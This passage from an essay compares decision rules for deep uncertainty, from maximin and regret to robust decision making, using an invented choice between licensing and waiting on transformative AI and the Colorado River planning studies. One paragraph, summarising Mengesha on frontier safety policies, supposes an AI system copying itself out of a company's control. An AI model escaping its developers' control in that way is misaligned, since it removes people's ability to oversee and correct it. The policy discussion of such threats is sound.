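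Partial knowledge can be worth nearly as much as full knowledge. If the government learned only whether the Early world was coming, it would license if so and wait if not, gaining 11 points on the short forecast and six on the long one. But a study that cannot change the decision is worth nothing to the government. For example, if a minister trusts the long forecast and no result of a proposed study could raise her probability for the Early world above 0.3, she will wait whatever the study finds.

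These figures assume that the knowledge comes before the choice and takes no time to get. If a minister trusts the short forecast and expects to lose more than 14 points by waiting, she should not delay a licensing law, even to get a perfect forecast.

### Rules without probabilities

Ministers who trust neither forecast might prefer a rule that needs no probabilities. Under maximin, they find each policy's lowest score and choose the policy for which it is highest:

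choose the *a* with the largest value of min over *w* of s(a, w).

Licensing's lowest score is 20, in the Late world, and waiting's is 10, in the Early world, so the ministers choose licensing. Maximin guarantees the country a score of at least 20 whichever world occurs, so the guarantee does not depend on any forecast. However, the rule ignores how likely each world is. The ministers would still choose licensing, and give up 70 points in the Late world, even if everyone agreed that the chance of the Early world was one in a million. Maximin also does not always favour precaution against AI. If licensing scored nine in the Late world instead of 20, the ministers would choose waiting.

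Another rule uses regret, the difference between what a policy scores in a world and what the best available policy would have scored there. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

regret(a, w) = (max over *b* of s(b, w)) − s(a, w)

choose the *a* with the smallest value of max over *w* of regret(a, w).

The largest regret is 70 for licensing and 60 for waiting, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret waits. Lempert and colleagues defend measuring regret on the grounds that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in retrospect.

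The trouble is that regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose someone also proposes a complete ban on training advanced AI, which would score 90 in the Early world, 30 in the Middle world and zero in the Late world:

| Policies available | Policy | Regret in Early | Regret in Middle | Regret in Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two | Licensing | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
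| Two | Waiting | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Three | Licensing | 20 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Three | Waiting | 80 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Three | Ban | 0 | 30 | 90 | 90 |

The government rejects the ban because it has the largest regret of the three options, but proposing it has changed the government's choice from waiting to licensing. A minister who wanted licensing could therefore get it by proposing a ban that nobody would support.

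### Rules for sets of probabilities

The ministers know something about the probabilities, and it seems wasteful to ignore it. They could keep both forecasts and treat them as a set. Philosophers call such sets imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Jacob Chandler notes that models using them have spread from philosophy to statistics, engineering and economics.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), analysed a cautious way of using a set *C* of probability distributions. The government works out the expected value of each policy on every distribution in the set, notes the lowest, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

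choose the *a* with the largest value of min over *p* in *C* of EV_p(a).

With both forecasts in the set, licensing has a minimum of 37 and waiting has one of 38, so the government waits.

The rule's best defence is that it makes sense of Ellsberg's urn. A player who compares bets by their lowest chance of winning will prefer red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and no single probability distribution fits both preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if using this formula, for some set *C*. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as being able to rank any two options and never preferring one that is worse in every state of the world.

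Two of their conditions, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence, are more distinctive. Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Suppose a player is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If a coin toss decides which of these colours wins, her chance is exactly one third whatever the urn contains, so she has a reason to prefer the coin. Under certainty-independence, mixing each of two options with the same sure prize does not change which of them she prefers. This is weaker than the corresponding condition in ordinary expected utility theory, which also covers mixtures with uncertain prizes.

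Strict uncertainty aversion would lead the invented government to toss a coin between licensing and waiting. If the government counts the average of the two policies' scores in each world as the result, the coin toss has an expected value of 47.5 on the short forecast and 53.5 on the long one. Its minimum, 47.5, is well above the 38 for waiting. Ministers would then have to justify the coin toss to the people bound by its result. A policy that combined features of licensing and waiting would be a more sensible way to hedge.

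Without the coin, waiting wins by one point, and the result depends on which forecasters the ministers listen to. Suppose they admit a third group, which gives the Early world a probability of 0.7, the Middle world 0.2 and the Late world 0.1. On this forecast, waiting has an expected value of only 26, so the government now chooses licensing. If the ministers admitted every possible probability distribution, each policy's minimum expected value would be its lowest score in any world, and the rule would become maximin. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives extreme distributions too much influence, since moderate ones have no effect on the choice.

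More permissive rules let the government do anything that is reasonable on some forecast. Under E-admissibility, a policy is permissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one distribution in the set. Licensing is best on the short forecast and waiting on the long one, so both are permissible. Under maximality, a policy is permissible unless a single other policy beats it on every distribution. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives a numerical example in which these rules differ, and they also differ on the coin toss. With only the two forecasts in the set, E-admissibility rules out the coin toss because it is best on neither. Maximality allows it because licensing does worse than the coin toss on the long forecast and waiting does worse on the short one.

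A government has to do something, and permissive rules leave it to choose arbitrarily, although defenders of these rules can say that this reflects evidence that does not favour either policy. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a single distribution can make a policy permissible however many others count against it. A stricter rule that permits a policy only if it is best on every distribution does not help, because it would forbid both licensing and waiting.

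*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the strict and cautious approaches. It calls an option objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative on every distribution, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected value is at least as high. If the ministers consider only licensing and waiting, neither is objectively rational, but waiting is subjectively rational because its minimum expected value is one point higher.

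### One table of scores, different policies

The results for the two original policies are as follows. A higher number is better except in the row for regret:

| Rule | Licensing | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Expected value, short forecast | 57 | 38 | Licensing |
| Expected value, long forecast | 37 | 70 | Waiting |
| Maximin | 20 | 10 | Licensing |
| Minimax regret | 70 | 60 | Waiting |
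| Maxmin expected utility, both forecasts | 37 | 38 | Waiting |
| E-admissibility, both forecasts | Best on one | Best on one | Either |

The last four rows use the same scores, and the last two also use the same pair of forecasts. Two ministers could therefore agree about every fact and value in the example and still adopt opposite laws. Both could call themselves cautious, because one would be guarding against the lowest score and the other against the lowest expected value.

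This disagreement is about how to act on a given state of knowledge, so more research on AI would not settle it. A minister who has already made up her mind can also exploit it by looking for the rule that supports her. The ministers can make this harder by agreeing on a rule before anyone fills in the table, though a shrewd minister may still guess what result a rule will give.

### The Bayesian reply

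Defenders of expected value, often called Bayesians, deny that the government has a free choice among these rules. Savage set out axioms for rational preference and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected value, with a single probability distribution and a single scale of value. The axioms require, among other things, that a person be able to rank any two options and obey the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's players violated. Maxmin expected utility conflicts with the sure-thing principle, and permissive rules leave some pairs of options unranked. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others.

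Because a critic might simply reject the axioms, Bayesians also argue that people who break them will make inconsistent choices over time. For example, suppose a player uses maxmin expected utility and a referee draws a ball from the urn. The referee pays her 100 dollars if the ball is yellow. If it is not, she can still win 100 dollars by correctly naming its colour, red or black. Before the draw, she plans to name black, because she will then win if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly two thirds.

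Now the referee announces that the ball is not yellow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update a set of probabilities is to update each member separately. The chance of red then lies between one third and one, and the chance of black between zero and two thirds. The player compares the lower ends and switches to red. But a player who always switches is in effect betting on "red or yellow", and her chance of winning that bet may be as low as one third. By her own rule, she should therefore be willing, before the draw, to pay the referee up to 33 dollars to say nothing until she has named a colour.

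She could refuse to switch and name black because that was her plan. But then her choice would depend on the prize for yellow, which she can no longer win, much as someone might sit through a bad film because he has paid for the ticket. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that most economists would regard both avoiding information and honouring sunk costs as absurd or irrational. A Bayesian with a single probability for each colour has no reason to pay to avoid free information in a game like this. The objection matters for AI policy because a government that used maxmin expected utility might refuse to commission a study for fear of how it would react to the results.

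Permissive rules have a similar problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga has used to argue against imprecise probabilities. Suppose the government can adopt a measure that gains 12 points in the Early world and loses 6 in the others. Its expected value is negative on the long forecast, so the government may reject it. The government then considers a second measure, which loses 10 points in the Early world and gains 8 in the others. Its expected value is negative on the short forecast, so the government may reject it too. Yet together the two measures would have gained 2 points in every world. A Bayesian government would never reject both, whatever probability it gave to the Early world.

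In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that these seemingly unreasonable results come from trade-offs that arise naturally when people face ambiguity. The urn player wants both to act on what she knows at each moment and to carry out a plan that was good from the start. If she knows she will be tempted to switch, she has an ordinary reason to limit her later choices, as people do when they leave their credit cards at home. One way she can do this is to pay the referee to keep quiet.

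This explains the player's behaviour, but it is less reassuring for a government, which will keep receiving news about AI and often cannot bind its successors. Still, the Bayesian axioms require the government to have a probability for the Early world but do not determine which one. A government could consistently choose 0.5 or 0.1, and the two choices lead to opposite policies. The argument from consistency is therefore a good reason not to apply the cautious rules mechanically over a series of decisions, but it does not settle which forecast is right.

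### Robust satisficing

Many analysts who advise governments on long-term policy recommend choosing a policy that does well enough under a wide range of assumptions. Economists call settling for a good enough option "satisficing", so this approach is called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a replacement for maximising expected utility when uncertainty is severe. They ask what outcome would be good enough and which policy would achieve it under the widest set of circumstances, rather than which policy has the best expected outcome.

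The rule can take two forms. The government can set a threshold *t* and count either the worlds in which a policy's score reaches it or the probability distributions on which its expected value does:

share of worlds *w* with s(a, w) ≥ t

share of distributions *p* with EV_p(a) ≥ t.

A government can choose the policy that is good enough in the larger share of worlds, or the one whose expected value is good enough under the larger share of probability distributions. The two methods can favour different policies even when the scores and the threshold are the same. Suppose that 55 points is good enough. Licensing reaches 55 in two of the three worlds and waiting in only one, so a government that counts worlds chooses licensing. A government that counts distributions might consider every probability of the Early world from 0.1 to 0.5, keep the probability of the Middle world at 0.3, and give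 equal weight to equal parts of the range. Licensing then reaches an expected value of 55 on 10 per cent of the range and waiting on about 47 per cent, so the government waits.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examined robust satisficing as it appears in robust decision making, a procedure for testing plans on computers. They sympathise with its motivation. Expected value based on one best guess can recommend a policy that does badly on most of the other distributions the evidence allows, while the rules for imprecise probabilities make the choice depend on one or two extreme distributions. Robust satisficing seems to take every distribution into account.

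One interpretation is that the rule is only a practical method, which busy officials can use to get good results without calculating the best policy. A person can accept that the best policy is the one with the highest expected value and still think that officials will find it more often by looking for something good enough. But a practical method needs evidence that it works, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet been able to observe how policies chosen this way turn out over the long run. The existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them. If we had good evidence about which methods succeed over such periods, Mogensen and Thorstad add, we would not be so deeply uncertain. They conclude that the case for the rule has to rest mainly on its plausibility as a standard for choosing.

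As a standard, robust satisficing may rely on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that a policy is satisfactory in "more" worlds, the government has to decide how much each world counts. If it counts the three worlds equally, it makes the same choice as someone who gives each a probability of one third, values satisfactory outcomes at one and all others at zero, and maximises expected value. In the example, licensing would score two thirds and waiting one third. On this reading, robust satisficing is a form of expected value maximisation with a crude scale of value and unjustified equal probabilities.

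Counting distributions gives a similar result. If the ministers treat their equal weighting of the range from 0.1 to 0.5 as a probability, the Early world has an average probability of 0.3. They could then calculate the expected values directly (47 for licensing and 54 for waiting) and would not need the threshold.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to this objection. A weighting is a probability only if exactly one of the things weighted is true. Exactly one of the three worlds will come about, so a government that counts worlds has no good answer to the objection. But if it counts probability distributions instead, there may be no single correct one, because opinions should be vague when the evidence is vague. The weighting would then measure how widely a policy has support among the distributions, without being a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is.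 They also note that people who recommend the approach often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists.

### Why good enough instead of best?

Someone who wants robustness could also choose the policy that is *best* on the largest share of distributions. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed this rule in the 1960s and called it the domain criterion. For probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5, waiting is best on about 63 per cent of the range and licensing on 37 per cent, so the government would wait.

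Mogensen and Thorstad compare the distributions to voters. Under Starr's rule each voter names one favourite, as in a British parliamentary election, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the ministers divide waiting into two options, one with a parliamentary review after three years and one with a review after five. The two are almost identical, and each is best on about half of the range where waiting used to win. Each now has around 32 per cent of the whole range, and licensing wins with 37 per cent. Civil servants can divide almost any policy into variants, so the result would depend on how they happened to list the options.

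Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which each voter supports every candidate she finds acceptable. Each probability distribution counts in favor of every policy that is good enough on it. If one version of waiting is good enough on a distribution, the other usually is too, so including both doesn't reduce the count for either. If the threshold for "good enough" is a fixed number of points, adding a losing policy never changes how the existing policies rank.

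This defence works only with an absolute threshold. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret, and regret depends on which policies are on the list, as in the example of the proposed ban. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold, which they argue also fits our idea of a catastrophe better. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

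Analysts have no agreed way to set the threshold, and a small change can matter. In the invented example, licensing and waiting each succeed in two worlds at a threshold of 50, but at 51 waiting succeeds in only one, while licensing still succeeds in two. A threshold also does not distinguish between a policy that just passes and one that is much better. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition and using other grounds to choose among the policies that pass. They think the biggest obstacle is that approval voting may not be the best voting method. Even if it is better than Starr's rule, it still has to be compared with many others, including some that need no threshold. They present their paper as the start of a discussion, and the rule is not yet settled enough for a government to claim that it determines the choice between licensing and waiting.

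### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these rules start from a table of scores, but a law on transformative AI may have effects for centuries, and nobody can trace most of them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asks whether this ignorance makes it impossible to choose on the basis of consequences.

She begins with a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes when other people reach their destinations, and eventually which children are born and what those children do. These effects neither fade nor cancel out. If an act has *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows in proportion to √*n*. The unforeseeable effects will therefore almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

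Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness should not trouble anyone who chooses by expected value. Helping the old lady could lead to the birth of a dictator, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. These possibilities have equal probability, so they add the same amount to each option's expected value, and only the foreseeable effects make a difference. This argument needs a principle of indifference, which says that people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to expect one than another. The general form of this principle leads to contradictions. For example, someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller one, because there are many colours. Greaves thinks that a restricted version must still be right, since doctors and scientists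 rely on something like it.

In "complex" cases, people have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply. She says governments face the same problem in any large policy decision, such as whether to go to war.

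An AI licensing law fits her description. It might set a precedent for careful control of later technologies, but it might also concentrate AI in a few licensed companies, which could use their position to resist control for decades. Suppose the ministers can say only that the long-run effects of licensing, compared with waiting, lie between a loss of 1,000 points and a gain of 1,000 points. Adding these effects to licensing's 19-point advantage on the short forecast gives a difference of anywhere from −981 to +1,019 points. The permissive rules allow both policies on either forecast.

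Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, draws a similar conclusion about charity. People who accept the maximality rule and admit how little they know about indirect effects have trouble defending many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their resources. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further and argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a problem for the person helping the old lady as well.

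Bayesians would tell the ministers to settle on their best estimate of the long-run effects, add it to the scores and maximise expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be right, but thinks it fails to explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Permissive rules don't explain the discomfort either, because nobody is troubled by picking one of two equally good options at random. She finds it more promising to say that in complex cases there is no definite fact about which policies are permissible. That may accurately describe the ministers' discomfort, but it doesn't help them choose.

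Greaves also raises a doubt about her own argument. People choose careers, have children and give up coffee with good reasons on both sides and no accepted way to weigh them, and most do not feel paralysed. Greaves regards constant paralysis over such choices as a pathology. She concludes that either it is also a pathology to give too much weight to the unease people feel about charity, or that unease comes from something other than the conflict of reasons. This gives planners some encouragement, although a bad law on transformative AI is much harder to reverse than a bad choice about coffee.

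The ministers could also score only the effects they have some evidence about, state that the table leaves out the rest, and follow Lempert and colleagues in aiming to leave good options to later generations. The omitted effects could still be large, but cluelessness about them is no reason to prefer waiting, because the effects of waiting over several centuries are just as hard to foresee.

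## Testing plans against many possible futures

A decision rule can only compare plans that somebody has already scored. Ministers usually begin with two or three rough proposals and little idea of where each would fail. They can find out by testing every proposal against many possible futures, without first agreeing on which future is most likely. They can then use the failures to write a better proposal.

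### From a few stories to thousands of futures

The older way of doing this is scenario planning. Planners write a handful of contrasting stories about the future, usually without probabilities, and ask how their plan would do in each. Lempert and colleagues credit the method with making people consider several views of the future, but think any small number of stories is bound to be wrong. Ten uncertain factors that can each take three values produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and four stories cover only four of them.

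Their alternative, robust decision making, uses computers to examine anything from hundreds to millions of futures. RAND describes it as a sequence of steps that planners go through repeatedly with the people affected:

1. **Frame the decision.** The planners list the actions they could take, the uncertain factors they cannot control, the standards by which they will judge the results, and the relationships that connect all of these.
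2. **Run each plan through many futures.** Every run combines one plan with one guess about how the world works.
3. **Find the conditions under which the plan fails.** A search program looks through the failed runs for a short description of what they have in common.
4. **Compare trade-offs.** The planners look at what each plan gains in some futures and gives up in others.
5. **Revise the plan.** They change it to deal with the failures, add new futures and start again.

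Planners using this approach run a model to see what would follow from each set of assumptions, including ones they think are wrong, rather than to forecast what will probably happen. Lempert and colleagues wanted a computer for this partly because people are good at ignoring inconvenient facts, whereas a program will search for counterexamples to a favourite idea just as it would for any other. People contribute the ideas for new plans.

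Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of all the parties. A finance minister and a security minister could therefore keep their different scores and look for a plan that both could accept. In Lempert and colleagues' demonstration, on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, none of the fixed strategies they tried was robust.

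### The Colorado River

Water managers have taken the method furthest. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and a 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) of its water a year among seven American states. The basin's climate is getting drier, but scientists disagree on how dry it will become and how likely each possibility is. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, began a study of the next 50 years, and RAND helped them use robust decision making.

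The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining many sequences of river flow, some from historical records and tree rings and others from climate models, with six assumptions about demand and two about how the reservoirs would operate. They tested the existing management rules in each one, checking, among other goals, whether enough water would reach the lower states and whether Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, would stay above 1,000 feet. The rules failed in many futures. Using the search program, the analysts traced the Lake Mead failures to two conditions, a long-run average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. The basin had already been through such conditions, so the evidence of this weakness did not depend on climate models.

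The analysts then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation. In futures where the water supply declined, the broadest package and one designed for reliability protected Lake Mead best, at a cost of 5.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year. A package that gave more weight to the environment cost about 5 billion and protected the lake less well. The fourth package, which most parties could agree on, contained only the measures shared by the reliability and environmental packages. It kept costs down but did less to prevent shortages.

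After the study, the states and the Bureau went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret, but the reservoirs kept falling. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that two decades of action have not been robust enough to stop the decline. The study had found many futures in which none of the four packages would be enough, so the decline is only weak evidence against the method, but it does show that governments can learn where a plan is weak and still not fix it.

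The operating rules for the reservoirs expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used a similar approach to compare possible replacements. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the procedure, which is known as decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Analysts tested each option in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. An option's robustness is the percentage of futures in which it meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060.

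To find the weaknesses, the analysts tried 15 statistics of river flow, such as the driest single year and the driest decade. For each one, a program searched for the cut-off at which about 90 per cent of its predicted successes were correct. The analysts then kept the statistic that best predicted failure. They found that one option would probably let Lake Powell drop below 3,500 feet if flow over the driest decade averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The average was 11.8 million between 2012 and 2021, the driest decade on record. Managers can therefore see, without putting a probability on drought, that choosing this option means relying on the future being wetter than the recent past.

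The tests had shown every party what each option would do, but the seven states still could not agree on who should go without water. In July 2026 the Bureau proposed a ten-year framework instead of rules lasting about 20 years, and warned that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

### Licensing and waiting put to the test

The invented government can follow the same steps on a much smaller scale. Its ministers decide that an expected value of 50 points is acceptable. They keep the probability of the Middle world at 0.3, as in both forecasts, and vary the probability of the Early world, *E*, which leaves 0.7 − *E* for the Late world. The expected values are then

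licensing: 70*E* + 18 + 20(0.7 − *E*) = 32 + 50*E*

waiting: 10*E* + 15 + 90(0.7 − *E*) = 78 − 80*E*.

| Probability of Early | Licensing | Waiting | Policies that reach 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | 37 | 70 | Waiting |
| 0.20 | 42 | 62 | Waiting |
| 0.30 | 47 | 54 | Waiting |
| 0.35 | 49.5 | 50 | Waiting |
| 0.36 | 50 | 49.2 | Licensing |
| 0.40 | 52 | 46 | Licensing |
| 0.50 | 57 | 38 | Licensing |

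Licensing passes only if the probability of the Early world is at least 0.36, and waiting only if it is at most 0.35, so neither policy is robust across the range from 0.1 to 0.5 that separates the two groups of forecasters. If the ministers set their standard at 37 points instead, both policies would pass across that range, and the test would not help them choose.

A compromise between licensing and waiting would not help either. When the probability of the Early world is about 0.354, both have an expected value of 49.7, so any compromise whose scores are a weighted average of theirs also gets 49.7 and fails. The ministers therefore need a policy that does something neither option does. A policy that scored 50 in every world would pass whatever the probabilities were, although it would not be the best policy in any world.

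### Starting from a best guess

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, tests plans in a different order. The planner starts with a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the plan stops being good enough. In the example, the robustness of a policy is

the largest *h* for which its expected value is at least 50 at every probability within *h* of the best estimate.

Suppose the ministers' best estimate for the Early world is 0.3. Waiting is acceptable up to 0.35, so its robustness is 0.05. Licensing is unacceptable at 0.3, so it has no robustness. If the best estimate is instead 0.4, licensing has a robustness of 0.04 because it is acceptable down to 0.36, and waiting has none, so changing the estimate by 0.1 reverses the advice.

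Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, mainly criticises methods that start from a best estimate and work outwards. He argues that under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so the method examines futures close to a doubtful guess and may never reach the ones that matter. Defenders reply that the estimate is the best the planner has, and that it is useful to know how much error a plan can tolerate. That is sensible for an engineer who has measured a cracked beam and worries about the accuracy of the measurement. But forecasters of transformative AI disagree by decades, so a minister who starts from one of their dates has already favoured one forecast over the others.

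### What planners have done for AI

For AI, most of the work so far has consisted of writing and discussing scenarios. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has set out four trajectories for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. These trajectories describe what AI might be able to do and give governments a common set of futures to plan for, but they don't show how any particular law would perform.

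RAND has run a series of games, called Infinite Potential, that put people into such futures. The players face a crisis in which AGI has advanced faster than the rules for it, and they have to decide what to do immediately and in the longer term. One RAND report draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. These used five scenarios, including a surprise in cyberspace and a dispute over energy on the Korean Peninsula. Another report draws on 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios, and some of these games may also be among the 26. Both reports list the capabilities and prepared responses that players thought they would need.

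Games of this kind are good at showing that nobody knows whom to call, but they are less useful for deciding how much to spend on preparation. AGI outpaces governance in every one of them, so none covers the Late world, in which the preparations turn out to be a burden.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, was more systematic. It listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and narrowed them to nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. Each of the nine either happens or does not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

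The choice of which combinations to discard matters a great deal, because ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of them. For example, the team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a national security priority without it. But a government might well join a race before AI research is automated because it expects that automation to come. The centre admits that people judge plausibility differently, and it consulted outside experts to find its blind spots.

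AI companies have their own plans for which abilities in an AI system would make them add safeguards or hold back a release. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these plans focus on preventing harm and leave it unclear how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For instance, an AI system might copy itself out of a company's control but prove unable to improve itself, and no company has a policy for what should happen then. Mengesha recommends using robust decision making to expose such weaknesses.

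He also proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do and what would trigger it. Officials could then spot gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Participants might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Companies have reasons to resist, since a published commitment limits their freedom to bargain later.

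The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations described possible futures, RAND's players gave advice, and Mengesha made a proposal, but none of them tested a plan quantitatively. The main obstacle to such a test is the framing step, in which planners have to say how their actions lead to results. The Bureau of Reclamation had a detailed simulation of the river's dams and reservoirs that managers already used, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies respond to a licensing law.

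Analysts can use robust decision making without agreeing on a single model. They could take several existing models of AI progress, add different assumptions about how many companies would comply, move abroad or hide their work, and test a licensing law against every combination. The results would be crude, but they might show, for instance, that the law fails whenever more than a certain share of developers leave the country. Ministers would learn more from such a finding than from another estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

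### Policies for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues work without such a model and sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They think some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a technical route nobody expects. For governments, these policies are to build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. All of them strengthen institutions without relying on a particular technology. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on an early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on a later one. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and reconsider the policies as evidence comes in.

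By this standard, the hypothetical government has been arguing about two policies that both depend on the timeline. Whichever side wins, it could hire people who can test AI systems.

The sorting responds to a popular argument that governments should plan for an early arrival because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept that this argument has force, but they point out that badly designed rules, besides burdening start-ups and research, can concentrate power by discouraging the open release of AI models and can hold back defensive uses of AI. The argument also sets no limit on precaution, since supporters of any further measure can point to a possible catastrophe. And preparing too little is not always the worse mistake. In the invented example, licensing in the Late world causes a larger loss than waiting in the Early world.

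They do accept the argument for national security, where they say policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They reason that being surprised by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building testing capacity too early. This is persuasive for testing, which is fairly cheap and remains useful later. It would not justify a licensing law, because the drawbacks of such a law in the Late world are what is in dispute.

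A government can wait for signs of job losses before it pays more to displaced workers. But retraining schemes and benefits that move with a worker from job to job take years to legislate and set up, so they have to exist before the losses begin.

Even policies meant to suit any timeline take time to put in place. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations will not be ready if the leaders of some AI companies are right and AGI is one to four years away. An agency that takes six years to staff would not help in the Early world. Their categories also rest on judgement, and they did not test the policies against a set of futures to see whether any failed.

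### Who chooses the futures?

A plan's success rate depends on the futures that somebody decided to include. Suppose the ministers count how often each policy reaches 50 points across a range of probabilities for the Early world:

| Range tested | Licensing passes on | Waiting passes on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 35% of the range | 62.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 60% of the range | 37.5% |

An official who wanted licensing could get it by testing the second range, and could defend the choice as prudent. The choice of range is disputed on the Colorado River. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts think the flow estimates in the Bureau's draft do not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. Scenario writers also choose which futures to include. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which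 anyone can freely download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". A reader deciding whether to restrict such models would therefore see only the futures that favour restriction.

Planners can reduce the problem by letting their critics add futures. The Bureau put an interactive version of its analysis online, and by November 2025 the 791 registered users had designed 356 strategies. Some of this work shaped the options in the draft.

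It also helps to pay more attention to the conditions under which a plan fails than to its success rate. The figures in the table change with the range, but licensing fails below 0.36 and waiting fails above 0.35 in both rows. Similarly, the Bureau's finding about a drought below 11.9 million acre-feet would largely hold if the Bureau added more wet years to its futures. But this does not help with a factor that nobody thought to vary. If every future assumes that only a few large companies can build advanced AI, running more futures will not show that a licensing law fails when thousands can.

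### Stories and probabilities

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

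Scenario planners can answer that their stories are not predictions, but readers will treat them as predictions anyway, as happened with *AI 2027*. Robust decision making is less prone to this problem because planners don't write a story for each of 23,508 futures. They describe only the conditions that make a plan fail, usually briefly. Stories are still useful, and Lempert and colleagues consider them unmatched in helping people imagine a world unlike their own. A minister may understand a drought or a cyberattack better after playing through one.

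Leaving out probabilities also causes problems. If planners count every future equally, a freak event weighs as much as an ordinary year, and the government may spend heavily to prepare for something that will almost certainly never happen. Equal counting also assumes probabilities without stating them, as robust satisficing does. The Bureau says that its percentages are for ranking options and are not chances of success, but a busy official who reads that a plan "passes in 60 per cent of futures" will probably think it has a 60 per cent chance of success.

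Sarma and colleagues suggest that plans for demanding scenarios often produce tools that also help in easier ones. An emergency telephone line between laboratories and governments is one example. Strict licensing is an exception, because it does well in the demanding world but scores only 20 in the Late one.

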